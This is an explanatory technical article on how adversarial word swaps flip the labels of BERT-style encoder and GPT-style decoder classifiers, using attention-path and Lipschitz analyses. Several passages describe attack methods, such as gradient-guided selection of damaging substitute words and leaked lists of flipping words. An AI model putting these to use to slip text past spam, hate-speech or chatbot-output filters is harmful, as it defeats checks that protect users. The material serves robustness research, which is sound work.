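# Adversarial robustness of BERT-style encoder classifiers and the role of bidirectional attention

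## How encoder and decoder classifiers read a text, and what an adversarial change is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers in use today build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. More specifically, it is an encoder, which can process each word using all the words before and after it. This is called bidirectional attention. The GPT models are decoders, which can process each word using only that word and earlier ones. Both kinds classify ordinary text well, but in both, a small, deliberate change of wording can reverse the label. It is an open question whether bidirectional attention makes the label easier to reverse.

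In a short Yelp review of a café, the reviewer praises the coffee, the scone and the atmosphere, then adds, "Nice place to hang out & read, and free WiFi with no login procedure." A BERT classifier labels the review positive, but changing "Nice" to "Fantastic" makes it label the review negative. The example comes from *SSCAE* (2024), which describes a program for generating such changes. *SSCAE* acknowledges that the two adjectives are not strict synonyms, but the swap makes the praise warmer if anything, and a person would be very unlikely to read the new version as a complaint.

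Encoders are no longer the most famous language models, but they are still heavily used. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, was downloaded 90 million times from the model repository Hugging Face in March 2025, according to Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*. One important reason is that encoders process large volumes of text with orders of magnitude less computation than large language models, and on classification tasks a fine-tuned encoder can match models with 100 times as many parameters, according to Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists spam detection and sentiment analysis as typical uses. Text classifiers also check the output of newer systems. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes banks that want to check a chatbot's reply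 for anything resembling financial advice before the customer sees it, and also mentions blocking hate speech and misinformation. In several of these uses, someone has a motive to get a text past the classifier, so accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it will withstand deliberate evasion.

### From words to a label

Both kinds of transformer first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries for BERT). The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. In BERT-base, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base), and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens.

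Self-attention does the mixing. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, set out the steps in a compact notation. Let $h_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer. From $h_i$ the layer computes three more vectors by learned linear maps: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

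$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)},\qquad s_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sums run over all tokens that token $i$ may attend to. Each weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much token $j$ contributes to the attention output $s_i$. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1, so $s_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

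The layer then projects the result back to full length and adds it to $h_i$. This addition is called a residual connection (or skip connection). It keeps the old vector, and attention contributes a correction to it. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with a residual connection of its own. Normalisation steps stabilise the numbers. Raschka's *Encoder- and Decoder-Style Transformers* places them after each addition.

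After the last layer, a classification head takes a single vector, the readout, and computes one score per label. With two labels, the difference between the scores is the log odds, $F(x)=\log\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})}$. The classifier predicts "positive" when $F(x)$ is above zero. An attacker who wants the café review labelled negative has to lower $F$ below zero, so the value of $F$ on the original text is the margin to overcome.

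### The two attention patterns

Take the four-token text "Nice place to read", and suppose for simplicity that all the scores are equal. Each row below gives the attention weights of one token, and each column is a token it can draw on. In an encoder:

| | Nice | place | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nice** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **place** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **to** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
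| **read** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In a decoder, a causal mask sets $\alpha_{ij}=0$ whenever $j>i$, and the remaining weights in the row share the total of 1:

| | Nice | place | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **place** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **to** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **read** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Real scores are unequal, so the fractions vary from text to text and from head to head, but the zeros stay the same. In a decoder, the vector for "place" depends only on "Nice" and "place" after one layer, and this is still true after twelve, because every vector that feeds into it also depends only on its own word and earlier ones.

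### Where the classifier takes its vector from

BERT puts a classification token (CLS), which stands for no word, in front of every text, and the head reads that token's final vector. This works because bidirectional attention lets the first position draw on the whole review. If a decoder used the same token in the same place, the token could attend only to itself, and its final vector would be identical for every review. Decoder classifiers such as GPT-2 therefore read the last token, the only position with access to the entire text.

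A third readout is the mean of all the final token vectors, which Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) use for classification in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* A decoder's token vectors can be averaged too, but most of them are computed from only part of the text. The vector for "Nice", for example, would contain no information about the words after it.

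The readout is partly a design choice. Leemann and colleagues note that BERT does not strictly need a classification token to function. Clavié and colleagues do without a classification head: they train ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to fill in a blank at the end of the prompt with a word or letter that stands for the label. After fine-tuning, this matched or beat the usual head on a range of benchmarks. An experiment that compares BERT using its classification token with GPT-2 using its last token therefore changes both the attention mask and the readout.

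### The two kinds of pretraining

There is a third difference, and it is harder to remove. Before a model learns any labels, developers pretrain it on large amounts of unlabelled text; only afterwards do they fine-tune it, that is, train it further on labelled examples of the task. Encoders usually learn to restore hidden words. The developer replaces a random share of the tokens, typically 15 to 40%, with a blank, and the model predicts the originals from everything that remains visible. Decoders learn to predict the next word. In the notation of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the two losses for a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are

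$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_M),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_M$ is the text with those positions blanked out. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats next-word prediction as a special case of the masked kind, in which the blanks cover everything to the right. One practical difference is that the next-word loss gets a signal from every token, and the masked-word loss only from the hidden ones. The original BERT had an additional exercise, next-sentence prediction, which was to judge from the classification token whether the second of two sentences really followed the first in the source text or was a random one from elsewhere. RoBERTa, a successor with the same architecture, dropped it. Even among encoders, then, the classification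 token does not always come to fine-tuning with the same preparation.

Most older comparisons of encoders and decoders used models that also differed in size, data and training schedule. Weller and colleagues removed those differences with Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe within each pair. The encoders were better at classifying ordinary text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. But the models in each pair still differ in attention mask and pretraining objective, so a gap between them could come from either.

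Experimenters also can't vary the pretraining objective and the attention mask independently, because next-word prediction needs the causal mask. Without it, the input would contain the answer. They can, however, change the mask between pretraining and fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues pretrained models of equal size with each objective, then fine-tuned all of them with bidirectional attention and the mean readout. Masked-word pretraining generally gave higher accuracy, while the next-word models were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. Pretraining evidently has effects that persist after the mask changes, and these could well include effects on robustness to attack.

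### What an attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for a text $x$ as a second text $x'$ that the classifier labels differently, $f(x')\neq f(x)$, and whose similarity to $x$ stays at or above a threshold, $\text{Sim}(x,x')\ge\varepsilon$. Attacks often add other rules, such as a cap on the number of words replaced or a list of permitted substitutes. The similarity threshold and any added rules define a set of allowed edited texts, $S(x)$. A classifier is robust at $x$ if no text in $S(x)$ flips a correct label.

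The choice of this set greatly affects how often attacks succeed. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares two attacks that both take replacement words from a BERT model. One required a sentence similarity of at least 0.2, and the other required at least 0.936. Against the same classifier for Yelp reviews, the lenient attack succeeded 93% of the time and the strict one 32%.

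Similarity scores also only approximate human judgment. When Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers whether individual word swaps preserved the meaning, the answers were mostly no, and they estimate that 96 to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks fail to preserve it. Their standard is demanding, since every swap in a text must earn an average rating of at least "somewhat agree", and the estimate makes the simplifying assumption that swaps are independent. A looser standard requires only that a person would still give the text its original label. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to their own one-word attack, and annotators judged that the original label still fit 87% of the news items and 93% of the film reviews. The looser standard seems more relevant to a classifier's reliability, because a classifier that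 reads a text as a complaint after "nice" is changed to "fantastic" has made a mistake, even though the two words differ slightly in meaning.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input number. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the answers, which include confidence scores in the version that Jin and colleagues study. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who uses access to the model to find the words that flip the most labels, then leaks the list to people without access.

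### Counting successes

Two numbers summarise an attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack flips. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right afterwards. Suppose a test set has 100 texts, the classifier labels 90 of them correctly, and the attack flips 60 of those 90. The success rate is 60/90, or 67%. Thirty texts out of 100 remain correct, so accuracy under attack is 30%. In general,

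$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

and here $0.90\times(1-0.667)=0.30$. The two numbers can rank classifiers differently. A second classifier with only 60 correct answers, 33 of which the attack flips, has a lower success rate (55%) and also a lower accuracy under attack (27%).

Both numbers depend on how thoroughly the attack searches $S(x)$. An attack can fail even when another edit in $S(x)$ would have worked, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true accuracy for that set of edits.

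### Random noise, chosen words and shifted vectors

A classifier can tolerate most changes and still be easy to attack. Xu and colleagues measured this on BERT-base by trying every vocabulary word at every position in a sample of sentences from a news dataset and a film review dataset. When a sentence was paired with a random word, the word flipped the label in at least one position in about 9% of cases for news and 16% for film reviews. Their attack, which picks a single word from a short list of the most damaging ones, succeeded on 83% of test texts for news and 94% for film reviews, even though it also had to keep the sentence similar to the original, which the exhaustive test did not require. Sensitivity is the average effect of changing a random token, so low sensitivity does not guarantee much about worst-case robustness.

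The remaining distinction concerns what the attacker moves. Text is discrete: the attacker can write "Nice" or "Fantastic" and nothing in between. Inside the model, though, the swap is a jump from one embedding vector to another, and calculus applies to vectors. Xu and colleagues use a first-order approximation to predict the effect of replacing word $w$ with $w'$ at one position:

$$\log f(y\mid x')\approx\log f(y\mid x)+\nabla_{e_w}\log f(y\mid x)\cdot(e_{w'}-e_w)$$

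where $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, and $e_w$ and $e_{w'}$ are the two embeddings. One gradient computation thus yields an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and the attacker only needs to test the most promising candidates on the model.

Instead of changing words, some methods shift the embeddings directly by a small amount in the most harmful direction. These shifts are convenient for training and proofs, but almost none of the shifted vectors correspond to real tokens. BERT's 30,000 or so embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and the distance from "Nice" to "Fantastic" may be far larger than the shifts a given method considers, so a classifier that withstands every small shift around "Nice" can still fail on "Fantastic".

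## Theory: the routes a changed token can take to the classification output

When an attacker replaces "Nice" with "Fantastic", only that word's embedding vector changes in the input to the first layer. The classification head computes the label from a different vector, the readout, so the swap can flip the label only if the attention layers carry the difference from the edited position to the readout.

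A causal mask closes some of the routes between positions that an encoder keeps open. Each token's attention weights add up to 1 with or without the mask, so the encoder splits the same total among more routes. Having more routes therefore doesn't necessarily make the encoder easier to attack.

### What one attention layer does with a changed token

The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another, is the standard tool for following a small change through a network. Multiplying it by a small change in the input vector gives the approximate change in the output vector. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) describes the Jacobian as a measure of how sensitive one token's vector is to small changes in another's.

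Let $i$ be the edited token and $r$ the token whose attention output we follow, $s_r=\sum_j\alpha_{rj}v_j$. Written with matrices, the three learned maps are $q=W_Qh$, $k=W_Kh$ and $v=W_Vh$. A change in $h_i$ therefore changes the value $v_i$ and the key $k_i$. If $r$ and $i$ are the same token, it also changes the query $q_r$. The derivative has one part for each:

$$\frac{\partial s_r}{\partial h_i}=\underbrace{\alpha_{ri}W_V}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\frac{\alpha_{ri}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(v_i-s_r)(W_K^\top q_r)^\top}_{\text{key}}+\underbrace{\mathbf 1[i=r]\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j\alpha_{rj}(v_j-s_r)(W_Q^\top k_j)^\top}_{\text{query}}$$

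Here $\mathbf 1[i=r]$ is 1 if the edited token is token $r$ and 0 otherwise. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) derives the same decomposition in slightly different notation.

The value part is the simplest. The attention output at token $r$ includes token $i$'s value vector multiplied by $\alpha_{ri}$, so any change in that vector is multiplied by the same weight.

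A change in token $i$'s key affects the output through the softmax. If the token's score rises by a small amount $\delta$, its weight rises by $\alpha_{ri}(1-\alpha_{ri})\delta$, and every other weight $\alpha_{rj}$ falls by $\alpha_{rj}\alpha_{ri}\delta$. The output at $r$ therefore changes by $\alpha_{ri}(v_i-s_r)\delta$, where $s_r$ is the weighted average of the values $r$ was already receiving. Extra attention to a token thus changes the output only to the extent that the token's value differs from that average.

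The query part applies when the edited token is the one attending. A new query changes the token's score for every key, so all of its attention weights can shift. In BERT, this part is zero for the readout in the first layer, because an attacker can edit the words of a review but not the classification token. By the second layer, the classification token's vector has changed, and its query changes with it. In a decoder whose last token is an ordinary word, an attacker who edits that word can change the readout's query in the first layer.

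If the mask prevents token $r$ from attending to token $i$, then $\alpha_{ri}=0$, and both the value part and the key part of the formula disappear.

A small calculation shows how the parts interact when the change is a whole word. Suppose the readout attends equally to four tokens, and each value is a single number: 1 for "Nice" and 0 for the others. The attention output is 0.25. Now the attacker substitutes a word with value −1 and a key that raises its score by 1.10, enough to increase its weight from 1/4 to 1/2:

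| What changes | Attention output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| The value only | −0.25 |
| The key only | 0.50 |
| Both | −0.50 |

Changing the key alone raises the output, but when the value has also changed, changing the key lowers the output further. The Jacobian misses this interaction because it calculates each effect at the original value and weight, then adds them. It predicts an output of about −0.04, but the true output is −0.50. Derivative-based formulas become exact as vector shifts shrink to zero, but they can be far off for word swaps.

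Do and Thai examined how much the key and query parts matter in trained models. They looked for directions in which a small change to a token's vector would shrink if the attention weights stayed fixed, but grows because the weights respond. In layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, at one chosen input, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every direction has this property. A random search found no such direction within its search limit, which fits the earlier observation that random changes are a poor guide to the effects of chosen ones. They also found such directions in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, using two text prompts per model. All four models are decoders, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect is larger or smaller with bidirectional attention. Most of the results below hold the attention weights fixed, and the experiment shows that a theory with this assumption can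 predict that a change will shrink when it actually grows.

### Which vectors change and which stay clean

Attention is the only step in a layer that moves information between positions, so it alone decides where the change can spread.

In an encoder, a change to token $i$ can affect every position in one layer. Softmax gives every permitted token a weight above zero, so all $n$ tokens receive something from token $i$, and their vectors can differ after the first layer. In a decoder, only the $n-i+1$ vectors for token $i$ and the tokens after it can differ, however many layers follow. If the attacker edits "to" in "Nice place to read", the decoder's vectors for "Nice" and "place" remain identical to those for the unedited text in every layer. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a token in a decoder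 with no permitted route to the target position has exactly zero influence on the prediction there.

At each layer, the last token of the decoder can still draw on $i-1$ unchanged keys and values, whereas every key and value in the encoder may have shifted by the second layer. If someone changes "read" to "leave", an encoder can revise its vector for "Nice" to reflect the new ending, and the classification token then receives both the revised vector and the edited word. A decoder's vector for "Nice" stays the same, so the last token has to combine the old opening with the new ending by itself.

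A causal mask guarantees that vectors before the first edited token stay the same, but this guarantee does not cover the last token's vector, which the classifier reads. The last token can attend to every edited position and may put nearly all its attention weight on those positions. If the attacker edits the first word, the mask leaves no vector guaranteed to stay the same. In a bidirectional encoder, an edit can change every vector, but the change in any given vector may be negligible.

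The guarantee is more useful when the classifier averages all final vectors. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the final vector of token $j$, then the decoder's mean readout changes by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\Delta_j$$

and the terms before position $i$ are exactly zero. An edit to the last word of a 100-token review changes one of the 100 vectors in the average. An edit to the first word can change all of them, as any edit can in an encoder.

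### Adding up the paths

Over several layers, a change can travel along many paths. A path is a list of positions, one for each stage, that begins at the edited token and ends at the readout. For instance, the change might move from "to" to "read" in the first layer and stay at "read" for the next two. By the chain rule, the derivative of the readout with respect to the edited token is a sum over all such paths, where each path contributes a product of one factor per layer.

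Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, turn this sum into a bound. Write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the vector of token $i$ before the first layer and $h_r^{(L)}$ for the readout after $L$ layers. With the indices arranged to match the notation used here, their result is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_r^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\|\;\le\; C^L\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} w^{(L)}_{r,k_{L-1}}\cdots w^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,w^{(1)}_{k_1,i},\qquad w_{ab}=\sum_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ab}+\mathbf 1[a=b]$$

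The left side is the largest factor by which a tiny change at token $i$ can grow before it reaches the readout. Each $w_{ab}$ is the weight with which token $a$ attends to token $b$, summed over the heads of a layer, plus 1 if $a = b$, because the residual connection carries a token's own vector forward. The constant $C$ accounts for the learned matrices and the feed-forward networks. It is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change for any layer.

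The proof by Barbero and colleagues treats queries and keys as independent of the values, which removes the key and query parts of the Jacobian, and it omits layer normalisation. They state the bound for decoders, but the mask affects the proof only by setting some weights to zero. The same steps therefore give a bound for encoders, where paths may also move backwards through the text.

Counting the paths is a matter of combinatorics. In the encoder, each of the $L-1$ intermediate positions can be any of the $n$ tokens, so every input token has $n^{L-1}$ paths to the readout. In a decoder that reads its last token, the positions can never move backwards: $i\le k_1\le k_2\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n$. The number of such sequences is

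$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

With four tokens and three layers, every token in the encoder has 16 paths to the classification output. In the decoder, the tokens have 10, 6, 3 and 1 paths, from first to last. The third token, "to", has three because the change can move to "read" in the first, second or third layer. The last token, "read", has one because the change can only stay there.

With a realistic 100 tokens and 12 layers, each encoder token has $10^{22}$ paths to the classification output. In the decoder, the first token has about $4\times10^{14}$ paths and the last still has only one.

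These counts are a poor measure of how much influence reaches the output, because the paths have different weights and those weights add up to a fixed total. For each token $a$, the attention weights of one head add up to 1, so with $H$ heads the factors $w_{ab}$ add up to $H+1$. If we sum the path weights over all possible edited tokens, each layer contributes a factor of $H+1$, and the total is $(H+1)^L$. This total is the same for an encoder and a decoder, so in the bound with fixed attention weights, the causal mask only redistributes influence among the positions.

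### Four tokens and three layers

The redistribution is easiest to see in the four-token text from before. Suppose that there is one attention head per layer, that every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it may attend to, and that there are no residual connections. Three layers then give the following path weights at the readout:

| | Nice | place | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
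| **Encoder: paths** | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Encoder: weight** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Decoder: paths** | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Decoder: weight** | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the encoder, each path has weight $(1/4)^3=1/64$, and 16 of them add up to 1/4. In the decoder, early tokens have more paths, and each path tends to have more weight because early tokens attend to fewer tokens. "Nice" can attend only to itself, so any path that reaches it stays there, with weight 1 at each remaining step.

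The two-layer case has a simple formula. The last token gives weight $1/n$ to each token $j$ in the upper layer. In the lower layer, token $j$ gave weight $1/j$ to the first token. Adding over all the intermediate tokens gives

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)=\frac{H_n}{n}$$

where $H_n$ now stands for the sum in brackets, known as the harmonic number. For four tokens, the first token has weight 25/48, or 0.52, after two layers. For 100 tokens, it has about 0.052, roughly five times its weight in the encoder.

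By the same argument, token $i$ has a weight of $(H_n-H_{i-1})/n$. With 100 tokens, the first 37 have more weight in the decoder than in the encoder, and the rest have less. The last token's weight is $1/n^2$, one hundredth of its weight in the encoder.

Adding layers concentrates more of the weight on the first token. In the four-token text, twelve layers of equal attention would give "Nice" more than 99.9% of the total. Such a decoder would be almost useless as a classifier, because it would label nearly every review by its first word. Real decoders classify well, so something in them must counteract this concentration.

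### What residual connections and learned attention change

One counterweight is the residual connection. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, write the path sum for a decoder as a product of matrices, $(I+A^{(L)})\cdots(I+A^{(1)})$, where $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. In the four-token decoder, each row of this product adds up to $2^3=8$. Dividing by 8 makes the weights comparable with those in the table:

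| | Nice | place | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoder, no residual connections** | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Decoder, with residual connections** | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The last token's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.24 because the residual connection carries its own vector to the output even if attention carries none of it. The third position now has the lowest weight. In an encoder that classifies from its first token, the same calculation gives that token 0.34 and each of the others 0.22, so the mask now makes a much smaller difference. Lee explains that residual connections slow the mixing of information because each token gets its own representation back after every round.

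The calculation assumes that the residual connection and the attention output contribute equally. In a trained model, their relative contributions vary by layer and token, and a larger residual contribution would preserve more of each token's own vector.

Training also makes attention uneven, which can completely override the pattern that equal attention produces in the table. Suppose every token in the encoder gave weights of 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02 to the four words. Without residual connections, the path weights after three layers would be exactly those of the equal-attention decoder. Conversely, a decoder could learn to have each token attend almost entirely to itself in the first two layers, and have the last token attend equally to all four words in the third. Its path weights would then be close to 0.25 each.

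It is hard for the readout to ignore a particular word. Lee and Clark distinguish the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens in between, which they call a runway. The last token can reduce its attention to "Nice", but "place" and "to" may already have absorbed information from "Nice", and the last token cannot separate that information from the rest of their vectors. Blocking a suspicious word would require the intermediate tokens to give it little weight too. The same problem arises in an encoder, which has more possible intermediaries because tokens both before and after the word can carry its information. Neither kind of model can block a permitted route entirely, because softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero.

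### Over-squashing and the pull towards the first token

Researchers who study decoders have proved related results, mainly to explain why language models lose information from long prompts. They borrow the term over-squashing from the theory of graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph. Lee defines over-squashing as compressing a growing amount of information into vectors of fixed size, so that some of the information is distorted or lost.

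*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed analysis for decoders. It used an earlier version of the path sum above to bound the effect of each input token on the last token's final vector. To simplify the analysis, it replaced layer normalisation with constants and assumed that the attention weights do not depend on the input. Under these assumptions, early tokens have many paths to the output, while the last token has one. Under further conditions on the normalisation and the attention weights, the output depends only on the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. The paper describes this as a limiting case that many mechanisms prevent in practice.

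They supported the analysis with simple copying tests on Gemini 1.5, a Google language model. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It was considerably better at returning a zero at the start of the row. This result fits the path count, but position was not the only factor. Performance also improved when the researchers added a hint or replaced the row of ones with alternating ones and zeros, so the content of the text also affects how much information from a late token reaches the output.

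The same paper offers an explanation for the common finding that language models retrieve information better from the beginning or end of a prompt than from the middle. It attributes the advantage at the beginning to the larger number of paths, and the advantage at the end to a preference for recent tokens that the model learns in training. Residual connections may also contribute to the advantage at the end, since in the four-token calculation they raised the last token above the third without any learning.

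Low sensitivity to a position makes an attack harder because edits there have little effect, but it can also make the classifier less accurate. A review that ends "I wouldn't go back" has important information in its final words, and a model that gives those words little weight resists edits to them partly because it makes little use of that information.

A small upper bound shows that a token has little influence, but a token with a large upper bound may still have little or no influence. The path sum can therefore support the claim that a decoder is insensitive to some late tokens, if $C$ is not too large, but it cannot show that the decoder is highly sensitive to early ones.

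Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, avoid the assumption of equal attention and prove a more general result. They define $P_r^{(t)}(j)$ as the share of token $r$'s context that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$. For a causal mask, the share of the first token approaches 1 as the depth increases, and every later token satisfies

$$P_r^{(t)}(j)\le C'\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t,\qquad 1<j\le r$$

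for some constants $C'$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The reasoning is easy to follow if we take $\varepsilon$ to be a lower limit on the attention weights. Trace the context of the last token back through the layers. At each layer, at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the weight that sits at position $j$ or later moves to one of the $j-1$ positions before it. The causal mask prevents any of it from returning. The share that remains must therefore shrink by at least this proportion with every layer, whatever the words mean.

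The theorem covers learned, uneven attention, but its other assumptions are strong. It assumes a single head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or positional information. The query and key matrices must be bounded, and so must the product of the value matrices over all layers. The bound can also fall very slowly, by only about 1% over twelve layers for the second token if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The result gives the direction of a causal mask's effect, but the effect could be weak at the depth of BERT-base or GPT-2.

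Wu and colleagues also analyse position encodings that favour nearby tokens. The encodings shift attention towards recent tokens within each layer, while the mask continues to favour early tokens as layers accumulate. In their experiments, greater depth strengthened the bias towards the start, and the position encodings partly offset it.

Their result for prefix masks is the closest to the encoder case. Under a prefix mask, every token can attend to the first $K$ tokens, and the tokens after the prefix follow the causal rule. In deep networks, all the influence ends up with the $K$ prefix tokens, and each keeps a share above a fixed minimum. In an encoder, the prefix is the whole text, so the mask does not drive any position's share to zero, though the shares can still be very unequal.

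### From path weights to a flipped label

It remains to connect these weights to the quantity an attacker cares about, the log odds $F$. In the simplified model with fixed attention and no residual connections or feed-forward networks, the readout is a weighted sum of the word vectors. The classifier's log odds are then

$$F=\sum_i \pi_i e_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the path weight of word $i$ and $e_i$ is the evidence in that word, positive or negative.

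Suppose each of the four words carries evidence of +1. Then $F=1$ in both models, since the weights add up to 1. To flip the label by replacing one word, the attacker needs a substitute with evidence below $1-1/\pi_i$:

| Evidence needed to flip the label | Nice | place | to | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Decoder** | −0.4 | −4 | −15 | −63 |

The decoder is much easier to attack than the encoder at the first word and harder at the other three. An attacker would prefer the decoder if they can edit any word, but the encoder if they cannot edit the first. The second case is realistic because many decoders start every text with a fixed marker, which can act as an attention sink and absorb much of the attention. If the attacker edits a position at random, the average path weight is 1/4 in both models.

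Suppose that only "Nice" carries evidence and the other words are neutral. Then $F=\pi_1e_1$, and replacing "Nice" with any word of negative evidence flips the label in both models. The weight $\pi_1$ doesn't matter because it scales the original evidence and the attacker's change equally. So even in this simple setting, the answer depends on where the evidence is and which words the attacker may edit, as well as on the mask.

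In trained models, other factors could easily outweigh the mask. The constant $C$ enters the path-sum bound once for every layer, so a model whose $C$ is 10% larger has a bound about three times as large after twelve layers. The argument that the total influence is the same for both masks also depends on holding the attention weights fixed. Mudarisov and colleagues give a path-by-path bound for decoders without this restriction, using the full Jacobian of each layer, including the key and query parts. The factors in their bound depend on what the model has learned and do not have to add up to any particular total, so they could be larger in either an encoder or a decoder. The causal mask changes which positions matter, but that is not enough to determine whether an encoder or a decoder is more fragile.

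## Theory: limits on how far one token can move the output

The path-sum bound holds the attention weights fixed, but changing a word also changes the weights. A Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region or at a single input, covers both effects. If a classifier's log odds on a review are 3 and its Lipschitz constant is 2, any shift of the embeddings shorter than 1.5 leaves the label unchanged. A small constant would prove that a classifier withstands small shifts. If encoders had much larger constants than decoders, we would have reason to suspect that encoders are easier to attack.

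### Why attention needs bounded inputs

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be any size, meaning that no fixed limit on how fast the output changes holds for every input.

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 100 and −100, and each token's query, key and value all equal the token itself. The token at 0 has a score of zero with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is 0. If that token changes to 0.01, its scores with the other two become 1 and −1, its attention weights on them become about 0.67 and 0.09, and its output rises to about 57.5. When the other two tokens are at $m$ and $-m$, the derivative of the output at zero is $\frac13+\frac23m^2$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

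The growth comes from the query part of the Jacobian, because the token that moves is also the one attending. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the derivative at such a token grows with the variance of the other tokens. A causal mask doesn't prevent this, because the token at zero can still attend to the other two if it comes last.

In a real transformer, layer normalisation keeps the vectors bounded. It shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies learned scale factors and offsets. Before these learned adjustments, a vector of 768 numbers has length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The vectors entering an attention layer therefore lie in a ball whose radius $R$ depends on the learned adjustments and not on the text. On this ball, attention does have a Lipschitz constant, though Kim and colleagues point out that it depends on the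 range of the inputs.

### The bounds with and without a mask

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out upper bounds on this constant for both kinds of attention. Let $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the matrix that produces the attention scores, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For one head and a text of $n$ tokens, the bounds are

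$$\text{without a mask:}\quad \sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

$$\text{with a causal mask:}\quad \sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}$$

The two bounds differ only in the term under the square root, which is $4n+1$ for the encoder and $n+1$ for the decoder. The encoder's bound is therefore always less than twice the decoder's.

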